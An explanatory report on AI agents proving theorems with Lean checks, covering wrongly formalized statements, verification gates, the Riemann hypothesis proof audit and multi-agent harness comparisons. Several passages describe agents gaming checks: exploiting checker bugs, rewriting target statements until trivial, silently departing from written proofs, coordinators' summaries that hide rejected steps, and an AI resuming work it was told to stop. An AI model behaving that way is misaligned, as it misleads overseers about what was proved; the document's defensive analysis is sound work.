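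The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the user set, or whether the formal proof follows the written proof that comes with it. A mismatch in the statement is worse, because it can leave the user with no proof of the theorem. If only the proofs differ, the theorem is still proved, but the written proof may contain errors because Lean checked only the formal one.

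### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

A sequence converges to a number L if, for every ε > 0, all its terms from some point on are within ε of L. Suppose an agent writes the definition like this.

```
def Converges (a : ℕ → ℝ) (L : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ n ≥ N, |a n - L| < ε
```

The agent has left out the condition ε > 0 from the definition of convergence. For ε = 0, the definition requires a distance smaller than zero, so no sequence converges to anything. A theorem that begins "if a converges to L" is then true whatever its conclusion, because no sequence satisfies that hypothesis. The agent could prove that every convergent sequence has the limit 7, and also that every one has the limit 8, without an error in either proof. Asking the agent for one example that meets all the hypotheses would expose the problem, because it would be unable to prove even that the sequence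 0, 0, 0, … converges to 0.

Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula. A function in Lean needs a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, because a rule such as x · (1/x) = 1 comes with the condition x ≠ 0. They cause trouble when an agent copies a formula from a paper without accounting for them. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and an agent might write it as follows.

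`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ p < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4`

On paper, (p − q)² is the square of the distance between the two primes. In Lean, p − q is 0 here because p is the smaller number, so the last condition always holds and any two primes above N satisfy the statement. The agent can prove this version of the conjecture from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Writing (q − p)² instead would restore the intended meaning.

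A missing condition can also make a statement false. Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and Lean will never accept a proof of it. If the conjecture were still open, an agent could write a one-line disproof that Lean accepts and report it as a discovery.

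### What a sound gate has to test

The harness should keep the target theorem in a file that the agent can't edit. A tool called Comparator works this way. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, one party writes a challenge file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the other supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator's settings list the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use. It can also run a second kernel. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended that challenge files import nothing outside Mathlib, so that everyone can see what has to be proved.

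The project has to compile from its source files, and the gate then needs four tests.

| Test | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| No placeholders | A theorem that relies on a lemma nobody has proved |
| Only the standard axioms | A hard lemma that the agent has declared to be an axiom |
| Unchanged target statement | A complete proof of a different theorem |
| Independent checkers | A proof that exploits a bug in one checker |

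The command that lists a theorem's axioms covers the first two tests, because `sorry` adds an axiom of its own. The third test has to check the definitions as well as the theorem's statement. If an agent could edit the definition of a prime number, it could prove the false claim "n² + n + 41 is always prime" without changing its wording.

The fourth test became more important in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some Lean users began to wonder whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Running several checkers is still an easy precaution, since a proof that exploits a bug in one will usually fail in another.

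A Lean file can also run code while it compiles, which in principle lets it interfere with the check or with the computer. For this reason, Buzzard compiled the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox. A gate can export the finished proof as plain data and run the checkers on that, so that none of the agent's code runs during the check.

### The check of the Riemann hypothesis proof

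Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as a Lean library of 17 million lines, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. Nobody could read it before deciding whether to believe it, so the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through four questions that Xena had published eight days earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

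Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean has to assign a value there, as it does for 1/0, but the exclusion makes that value irrelevant. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind this statement. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is some evidence that its definitions are correct.

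The machine checks took most of a day, and Sutherland (2026) published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as they came in. By 16:43 UTC, all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors. The five main theorems, which include the analogous hypothesis for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions, depend only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official versions and found them byte-for-byte identical, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function.

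By about 18:17, Lean's kernel had accepted every module. Nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted the exported proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, a checker that Breitner had recently written, accepted it at 21:19, after just over three minutes. Con-leche also confirmed that the five theorems match a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, as Comparator did later. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem, so a bug like the ones found earlier in the year is much less of a worry.

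Some of the runs gave no verdict at first. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it did not support one of its types, and another checker, lean4lean, ran out of steps on five modules. Sutherland counted neither result as a rejection or an approval. The newer con-leche handled the type, and the five modules passed with a higher step limit. An automatic gate also needs to treat a missing verdict separately, because a harness that accepts work unless a checker rejects it would also accept work when the checker crashes.

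Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, although Claude had also helped find the proof. The verdicts came from programs that anyone can run, not from Claude's judgement, so this was not a serious conflict of interest. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same export file. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo that also found no errors. On November 21, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

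Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with the help of models from three companies, and by November 22 the draft had grown to 265 pages. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in the language of classical number theory and does not prove any of them outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the theorem is not in doubt. But mathematicians who want to know *why* the Riemann hypothesis is true don't yet have a complete written argument to learn from. In the announcement letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively.

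### Left to Solve

Experts had studied the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone tried to prove it. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point their AI agents at open problems, shows what can happen when experts haven't studied the statement first. According to its home page, "a proof checker, not a person" decides whether a submission counts.

In late November, the site listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had a statement in Lean. It also listed 1,986 known results that lacked a Lean proof. The checker had accepted 368 proofs, mostly of known results, and the site counted no open problem as solved. A few days later, the number of solved problems had reached 2,616, and Tom's Guide ran the headline *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

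Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, disputes that figure. According to DeMillo, thousands of the accepted entries still need a human decision, and many have already turned out to address the wrong mathematical question, though he does not give an exact count. He is a committed critic of machine-checked proofs, and the checks above contradict a headline on his blog that calls the Riemann proof invalid.

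On Left to Solve, though, the site's own figures support him. Its 2,616 solved problems outnumber all the open problems that had a Lean statement a few days earlier, so the total must include known results or problems whose Lean statements were written in those few days. Statements written that fast are likely to contain slips like those in the examples above. Hard problems that a slip has made trivial will also be solved first, as were those with loopholes when Aletheia attempted the Erdős problems.

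The checker probably worked correctly on these entries. The mistake was to treat a passed check as enough to show that an open problem had been solved, which also depends on whether the Lean statement matches the intended problem. A site like this could list a new proof as "checked, statement not reviewed" until someone who knows the problem has read the Lean version.

### Formal proofs that differ from the written argument

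Readers can also misjudge how much of a paper its Lean code verifies. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4.

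Even if the theorem in Lean matches the written one, the proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. Their written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean, it returned a proof that compiles but uses the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that "the proof was checked in Lean" would believe the wrong factorization.

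This happens because an agent revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, using the written argument as a guide, and nothing rewards it for staying close to the text. If the written argument is wrong, the agent can succeed only by departing from it. That helps anyone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it makes formalization a poor way to referee a paper, because the agent may silently repair the mistakes a referee is supposed to find.

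Bastounis and colleagues found two differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity. One is in a bound on the solution of an equation in terms of a given function F. The paper bounds m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. On the surface in question, F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave for k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about (1 + |k|)^m. That leaves (1 + |k|)^−3, and the sum over all k is finite because in two dimensions any decay exponent above 2 makes it converge. The Lean proof uses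 a decay exponent of 4, which requires one more derivative.

Since F has derivatives of every order, the extra derivative should not harm the main result. The other difference is larger. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by one quantity, while the Lean proof uses a different series of inequalities and reaches a bound with an additional quantity. The paper's bound doesn't follow from Lean's by simple substitution.

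Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They object to treating the code as a check of the paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, for example, still needs to verify it by hand.

They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often typical papers are mistranslated. But in their own examples, GPT-6 Astra located each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes when they asked about it, though confirming them took careful manual work. A separate agent assigned to compare the Lean file with the paper could find many such differences, which the agent that writes the Lean proof has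 no reason to report.

### What the check changes during a run

An agent cannot argue its way past a compulsory Lean check during a run. A model reviewer may accept a wrong step because of a scholarly reference or a confident explanation, but Lean's kernel returns an error until the step is correct. The error usually points to a particular line, which gives the agent a specific task instead of another round of comments. Chaudhuri found that even a basic agent that only alternates between writing Lean and running the checker can solve open problems.

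Compulsory checking does not help in the same way with the choice of lemma, because Lean rejects a proof whether the lemma is false or only the proof is wrong. Suppose an agent needs (n − 1) + 1 = n and states it for all natural numbers. A mathematician would accept this at a glance, but in Lean it is false at n = 0, because subtraction on the natural numbers gives 0 − 1 = 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Every attempted proof will fail, and the error messages may never show that the statement is false. The agent can find this out immediately by testing the first few values.

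An agent can also waste effort proving true lemmas. The kernel accepts any correct proof, including proofs of lemmas the main theorem doesn't need, so the count of accepted lemmas can rise for days without bringing the main theorem any closer to a proof.

A strict check on proofs also gives an agent more incentive to change the statement. If its proof keeps failing, it can add a hypothesis, alter a definition or restate the lemma, any of which may remove the errors. Suppose the intended lemma is too hard, and each time the agent rewrites the statement there is a 5% chance that it accidentally becomes trivial (the figures are invented). After 20 rewrites, the chance that at least one version is trivial is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the trivial version is the one the agent will prove. Resubmitting a proof to model reviewers is a similar search for errors that the check misses, but here the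 error is in the statement.

So the target and its definitions have to be locked before the proving starts. Intermediate lemmas can still change as long as Lean checks that they imply the target, because a trivial lemma then doesn't help the agent. Someone still has to read the target, and LeanMarathon has its Target-Reviewer do this before any Worker may start.

### Fields without the necessary definitions

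Reading the target is much harder in fields that Mathlib does not cover well. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, can't be stated in Mathlib alone because the library lacks some of the concepts involved, so Rute's advice to import only Mathlib doesn't help. A proposed Lean version adds more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code to state the conjecture. If an agent proved the resulting statement, people would have to study those lines to find out what it had proved.

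The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, raises the same difficulty. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to no family. Mathlib lacks most of these definitions, and Xena reported knowing of no one who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's versions carefully.

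Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof does rule out one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Lean could not have accepted a proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would become easier to prove, and Lean could still accept a proof despite the error.

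Algebraic number theory also has gaps, which led LeanMarathon's agents to use a dummy record in place of a number field. In late November, more than 96% of the open problems listed on Left to Solve had no Lean statement, though this was partly because people had spent little time writing them.

AI systems are filling the gaps quickly. Hales mentions a project at Meta that formalized a large part of 26 textbooks by May 2026, and another, launched in September, that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome the idea but are alarmed by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a hurried effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library is particularly hard to contain, because every agent that imports it can produce valid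 proofs about the wrong object.

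## What the human supervisor has to do

Lean cannot check whether a definition captures the object mathematicians have in mind, so a person has to read the definition. People also set the question, recognise a good idea in a failed proof, decide when to stop a run and choose what to publish. The best-documented examples of this work come from the AI co-mathematician, the Google DeepMind system that requires review of code and reports. Zheng and colleagues gave it to a few professional mathematicians, who used it on their own research without help from DeepMind.

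### The rejected proof that Marc Lackenby repaired

Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, tried the system on Problem 21.10 from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The problem is about presentations, which describe a group by generators and the relations they satisfy. For example, a quarter turn σ and a reflection τ generate the eight symmetries of a square, with the relations

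σ⁴ = 1, τ² = 1, τ⁻¹στ = σ⁻¹.

Removing any one of these relations leaves a presentation of an infinite group, which makes the original presentation "just finite". If the last relation is τ⁻¹στ = σ³ instead, the group is the same, because σ³ = σ⁻¹ when σ⁴ = 1. But removing σ⁴ = 1 then leaves a group of 16 elements, so this presentation is not just finite. The problem is whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

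The system confirmed with Lackenby what the problem meant, then started two workstreams, one to prove the claim and one to disprove it. One coordinator had a coding agent search for presentations that are not just finite, and it found two. The coordinator recognised that these did not refute the claim, since a group can have other presentations, and sent a report with a sharper conjecture for review. A reviewer agent spotted a way to prove the original claim, and the coordinator switched to that. Another review found a flaw in the resulting proof that the agents couldn't fix, so Lackenby received it marked as incorrect. He read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy".

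The strategy is to replace each relation r = 1 with two relations that involve a new generator b:

r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r².

Together, these force r and b to be 1. The second relation makes r⁻¹b⁻¹rb equal to r, and the first makes it equal to b⁻¹, so r = b⁻¹. Then r and b commute, the first relation becomes b = b², and b = 1. The new presentation therefore describes the same group.

The remaining step is to show that removing either relation makes the group infinite. Without the first relation, setting r = 1 satisfies the second for any b, so b can have infinite order. Removing the second relation is harder to analyse. Let H be the group that the original presentation gives without r = 1. The new group then consists of H and another group joined along the powers of r, and it is infinite if both contain elements other than those powers. The other group always does, but the agents did not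 know what to do if H contained only powers of r.

*Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (Lackenby, 2026) closes this gap in a few lines. If H contains only powers of r, it is cyclic, and so is the original group, which is H with r set to 1. Cyclic groups are easy to treat separately. Setting r = 1 would actually leave only one element, so the case that stopped the agents arises only when the original group is trivial.

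The system confirmed the repair and wrote it up. Lackenby generalised the theorem, added examples and resubmitted the paper to the AI reviewers, which found two minor issues. A human referee later saw that the proof could also cover another class of groups.

A harness that returned only approved proofs would have reported a failure here. Lackenby needed to see the rejected draft and the reviewer's objection, and he had to know enough group theory to judge both. He thinks the system works best for users who know the area.

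### Bérczi, Rezchikov and less successful users

Gergely Bérczi conjectured that certain coefficients that arise in geometry are never negative and form log-concave sequences, in which the square of each term is at least the product of its neighbours. One of the sequences is 1, 4, 6, 3, where 4² ≥ 1 × 6 and 6² ≥ 4 × 3. He prepared a note with the background, known methods and hints from earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for programs and formulas.

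In one workstream, the coordinator computed examples and found that the conjecture as stated failed in the two smallest cases. It also found that its planned proof would not work. It corrected the statement and had Gemini Deep Think find another approach. Changing the statement in this way is probably harmless, but it is also how goal drift begins, so someone who knows the purpose of the conjecture has to approve the change.

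The system returned draft proofs of two conjectures, and people were still reviewing them when Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper. *Positivity in classical enumerative geometry* (Bérczi and Fehér, 2026) reports that the drafts became proofs "after verification and rewriting". The proofs cover only the first cases that other AI tools had left open, and the general conjectures remained unproved. The humans had chosen the problem and revealed the pattern by rewriting the coefficients in a different basis.

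Semon Rezchikov brought a technical subproblem about Hamiltonian systems, which describe motion in physics. He supplied papers and discussed the problem with the coordinator until they agreed on its exact definition. The report contained a key lemma that essentially answered his question, and the lemma's proof held up under careful checking. Other AI systems had failed on the same prompt, but without repeated attempts this is weak evidence about which system is better.

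Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. They don't say how many, or what went wrong, so we can't tell from the three successes how often a mathematician should expect the system to succeed.

### Knowing when to stop or step in

Rezchikov also valued the system's help in quickly ruling out a failed approach, when he "could have easily spent a week dreaming about what was there".

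The decision to stop is hard to delegate to agents. Zheng and colleagues judge that current models are far worse than people at deciding what to do when something goes wrong unexpectedly. In benchmark tests, where nobody could intervene, the researchers had to impose a 24- or 48-hour limit because the system sometimes kept going when it struggled to produce a clean solution.

Sometimes a stuck agent needs only a hint. In *Maths with Claude*, a mathematician describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 on a lemma about which subset of a list minimises a certain formula. The plan was to change any subset step by step into one with a simple form, lowering the value each time. Claude tested 24 kinds of step with Python and found counterexamples to 22 of them. The mathematician picked one of the other two, but Claude could not prove it worked. The mathematician then suggested treating the formula as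 a function of a single added element. Within about five minutes, Claude proved that this function has no local minimum, so its smallest value on any interval is at one of the ends.

Other detours are less productive. In March 2026, machine-learning theorists described working with AI in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*. They had written a 50-page paper in three weeks the previous summer, instead of several months. But the AI kept proposing to return to a finished subproject after they had told it to stop, and it could spend hours on something as trivial as printing a loop counter. They also wrote that AI-generated proofs were right perhaps three quarters of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, all four proofs in an unchecked chain would be correct only about 32% of the time.

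When models respond slowly, each decision commits the supervisor to a longer wait. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a counterexample that settled a question about a machine-learning algorithm that had been open for nearly 15 years. The models took about 12.5 hours to answer 21 prompts about verification, an average of 36 minutes each. The researchers therefore explored several directions in parallel, which left them with more output to judge.

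### Why polished drafts mislead

Zheng and colleagues noticed early on that mathematicians associate good typesetting with rigour. That was reasonable when people mostly typed up a proof after working it out, but a model can typeset a wrong proof perfectly. After First Proof's February round, Scientific American described most of the submissions as "very convincing nonsense".

The mathematician Idrissi (2026) warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that polished writing can make a gap harder to notice. He finds that models write paragraphs about elementary details, then mention the key point only in passing. He looks especially for extra hypotheses and for theorems used where they don't apply. He also asks two or three other models to find faults, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

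Summaries can mislead too. The co-mathematician's user mostly talks to the project coordinator, which leaves out the detailed exchanges between agents. Users need this filter to follow several workstreams at once. But suppose reviewers reject step 4 of a proof twice and accept the third version, and the coordinator reports that all ten steps have passed review. The user then has no reason to check step 4 more carefully than the others. A summary can also hide a good idea. Lackenby could not have repaired the proof attempt if he had read only that it failed.

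### How long checking takes

An AI system can draft a 20-page proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it, according to Zheng and colleagues. This gap matters less when the human would otherwise have had to write the document. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a mathematical document detailed enough for automatic translation into a proof assistant. The work took two hours of computing and a day of human review, and cost $70. A document written by people took about five days. The agent had reviewed its own work in simulated peer reviews, but these missed many errors that only the human expert found.

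Checking a long research proof can take longer than the whole search for it. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) studies a process that repeatedly picks two of n coordinate axes and rotates their plane by a random angle. A rotation in n dimensions has N = n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and each step supplies one random angle, so the process needs at least N steps (45 for n = 10) to become thoroughly random. The hard part is proving that a constant multiple of N steps is enough. The best earlier bound had an extra factor of log n.

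Liu worked on the proof with OpenAI's Codex for about three days, then spent another day on repairs. He supplied the problem, the source papers and the strategy, and decided which claims to keep. He checked the theorem's statement and the main structure of the argument, but had not finished going through its more than 85 pages line by line, so he released it in August 2026 as a "preliminary proof report".

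Checking takes much less time when the AI points to a specific error. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real, including one in one of his own papers that his co-author had already noticed. He says he can verify a flagged mistake in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed, so a paper without flags still needs a full check before anyone can rely on it.

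### Interfaces that show what is uncertain

The co-mathematician has several features that direct the user's limited attention to the doubtful parts.

| Feature | What the user can see | What early users report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | The exact question, before the main work begins | Rezchikov settled the definition of his problem this way |
| Margin notes | Where a claim comes from, or that reviewers dispute it | A note alerted Bérczi to a key idea |
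| Warning on unfinished work | That a report may contain unresolved faults | Lackenby repaired a proof that the system had marked as incorrect |
| Permanent record of failures | Which approaches the agents tried and why they stopped | No specific example |

The record of failures also helps people who were not involved in the run. In the online discussion where Rute gave his advice on challenge files, Terence Tao wrote in November 2025 that much of the value of human proof-writing comes from the search, including what people learn from failed attempts. Bérczi and Fehér, for example, tried and failed to extend their results to a related counting problem, and their paper describes the step that is still missing.

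Nobody seems to have tested whether these features help users find errors. Zheng and colleagues ran the system on benchmarks, but in a mode that skipped the opening conversation, fixed the goal as "solve the problem" and returned a single answer. The evidence for the features is therefore a handful of favourable anecdotes. Researchers could test them properly by giving mathematicians reports with known errors, showing only half of the mathematicians the margin notes and warnings, and comparing how many errors each group finds and how long they take.

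Another risk is that users read only the marked passages. An argument that has come to satisfy its reviewers without being correct may carry no warning, and warnings elsewhere on the page could make it look safer.

### Deciding what to publish

OpenAI's October release shows how much checking a decision to publish can leave to others. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within 24 hours. The model had worked on each result for an average of three hours. An expert who needed two days per manuscript would take 1,444 working days, or about six and a half years, to read them all.

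In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that OpenAI treated the problems as solved before other mathematicians had a chance to check them. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as trusting an authority, which is no substitute for convincing himself. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution. They argue that mathematicians accept a theorem only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that large numbers of unread proofs use up the attention this requires.

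Their objection is strongest for the papers without a complete Lean proof, because a reader must check everything in them. With a complete Lean proof of the right statement, a reader can rely on the theorem without first studying the argument. Idrissi, who cares most about understanding, grants that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable. So a team that publishes many results at once should at least state, for each result, who has read the proof, who has compared the formal statement with the problem, and what remains unchecked.

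### Frequent steering or long runs

Zheng and colleagues think AI systems for mathematics should involve a human by default. Geordie Williamson, who has worked with DeepMind since 2020, similarly says in *Enter the centaur* (Thomas, 2026) that mathematics is entering a "centaur phase" in which the strongest results come from humans and machines together. An expert can notice a wrong turn early or suggest a route the agents have not considered. In the MechMath project, a mathematician found an error in a derivation, and the agent corrected it and stored the corrected rule for later proofs. Cao and colleagues report that the mathematician also proposed deriving a theorem about polynomials over finite fields from the case of whole-number coefficients, and that the agent proved the necessary lemmas.

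The case for long runs with little human input is that expert time is scarce and agents can try far more ideas than anyone could closely supervise, as with attempts on 4,000 problems. The August result on the zeta function came from a run whose user was not a mathematician. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem received no mathematics from humans beyond the statement of the goal, though they had a published proof to follow. Frequent intervention might have harmed the zeta-function run, since an expert could have stopped the subagent E2 when its assigned route yielded nothing.

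Both approaches have produced major results, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a collaboration in which Levent Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting. But nobody has compared the approaches on the same problems with the same model. Reports of autonomy are also hard for outsiders to verify. Google's team said that its February First Proof answers involved "absolutely no human intervention", and Scientific American noted that the second round's rules would verify this sort of claim.

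In long runs, the expert's work often comes at the end, as it did in the zeta-function run. Some projects have no expert at any stage. In November 2026, AI researchers who are not mathematicians released *Positivity and uniform log-concavity for rank-two Chern coefficients*, a paper on the coefficients in Bérczi's conjectures. They used ChatGPT for everything from the research ideas to the proofs and a DeepSeek model to check key claims, and they asked readers to verify the main conclusions.

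## Do the constraints help, or the extra computing?

Reviewer agents, supervisors and enforced retries all need extra model calls, so a constrained team usually does far more computing than the single model it is compared with. Extra computing can produce a large gain by itself. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success and Lean can check which proofs are correct, five independent attempts have about a 67% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.8⁵), with no coordinator or limits on who may edit what. To show that constraints help, researchers have to give the freer system the same model and computing budget, and most of the comparisons below don't do this.

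### A team without a token limit

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the AI co-mathematician on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the runs. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on, had scored 19%, or about nine problems.

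Zheng and colleagues credit the improvement to parallel workstreams, mandatory review and the system's tools. But the two tests differed in other ways. The harness Epoch normally uses for single models caps the number of tokens, while the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no cap on tokens or model calls. The standard instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also limit each Python call to 30 seconds, whereas the co-mathematician could build and test whole programs. It could also hand proofs to Gemini Deep Think.

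Zheng and colleagues report no score for the base model with the same amount of computing. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one of three independent answers would be right 1 − 0.81³, or about 47%, of the time. That is the most three attempts could achieve, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others never. Somebody would also have to pick out the right answer. Still, repetition might explain a large part of the gap.

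On an internal set of 100 research problems, the system also did much better than single calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Deep Think. Zheng and colleagues describe three of these problems. In one, the system turned a question about tilings into a logic problem that a standard solver could handle. In another, it searched the literature and found the exact statement of a theorem, which the single models lacked. They credit review only in the third problem, where reviewer agents found several logical errors like those the single models made, and the team corrected them.

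Single models have since overtaken the team. On September 12, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranks GPT-6.1 Sol first, at 100%, based on a run Epoch started on September 29. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so the old 48% and 19% aren't strictly comparable with the new scores. With scores this high, Tier 4 can no longer show whether a team adds anything to the best models.

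### What the STAR-PólyaMath ablations removed

STAR-PólyaMath, the system with a Python program in charge, scored 93.75% on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard contest problems. That corresponds to 45 correct answers in 48 runs. GPT-5.5, the model behind all the system's agents, scored 80.21% on its own.

With so few problems, a single one can account for much of the difference in scores. On the problem about polygons on a square grid, GPT-5.5 alone was right in one of eight runs. If STAR-PólyaMath solved it every time, that problem would account for 7.3 of the 13.5 points between the two scores. STAR-PólyaMath also averaged about 24 agent calls and 87 minutes per problem, and Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 with a similar number of calls.

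They did run ablations, which measure how much a system's performance falls when one part is removed. They used the older GPT-5.2 to save money. The table gives scores in percent, and the last row is for the model on its own.

| Version | Apex 2025 | Putnam 2025 | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.1 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| No exploration phase | 50.0 | 93.8 | 76.8 |
| No Meta-Strategist | 41.7 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
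| Meta-Strategist without memory | 41.7 | 83.3 | 25.0 |
| Debates without memory | 50.0 | 83.3 | 41.7 |
| Reasoner can't argue back | 50.0 | 75.0 | 41.7 |
| No return to earlier steps, no new plans | 16.7 | 37.5 | 17.9 |
| *GPT-5.2 alone* | 13.5 | 76.0 | 58.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that returning to earlier steps and replanning matter most, followed by the persistent supervisor. The order is plausible, but the last row makes the effect sizes hard to interpret. On the Olympiad problems, five of the six reduced versions did worse than GPT-5.2 alone. A model working alone can drop a bad plan at any time, but an agent in a harness that holds it to a plan probably gets stuck unless the harness includes a way to abandon that plan. So these ablations show how much the parts depend on one another, not how much each adds to the model.

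Removing a part also changes the amount of computing, since a system that can't make a second plan uses no computing on one. Wu and colleagues don't report how many calls the reduced versions made. The Olympiad column also covers only six problems, so each is worth nearly 17 points.

The benefit depends heavily on the model. On Apex 2025, the full system raised GPT-5.2 from 13.5% to 52.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 only from 40.6% to 43.8%. A mixed team, with GPT-5.5 as Reasoner and Verifier and Opus 4.7 as Meta-Strategist, scored 58.3%, about 22 points below GPT-5.5 alone. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. A supervisor that can abandon plans may do damage when it judges them badly.

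### LeanMarathon against a commercial agent

LeanMarathon, which gives each of its four kinds of agent a narrow scope, proved all seven target theorems from two papers in three runs. Zhang and colleagues gave the same papers to Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, which failed on both. It worked on the Erdős–Graham paper for 40 hours and left gaps in the two deepest results. On the other paper, it spent 24 hours on one theorem and returned a 24-line file with no proof.

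This is good evidence that LeanMarathon can formalize difficult papers, but weak evidence that narrow scopes help, because the two systems differed in almost every other way. LeanMarathon's agents run on GPT-5.5, while Aristotle is a separate closed system. Aristotle decided when to stop, while LeanMarathon's harness kept starting Workers until every lemma had a proof. LeanMarathon's three runs cost about $1,070 at list prices. Zhang and colleagues had also redesigned their harness after an earlier version failed for twelve days on the same Erdős–Graham paper, and Aristotle had no comparable trial run.

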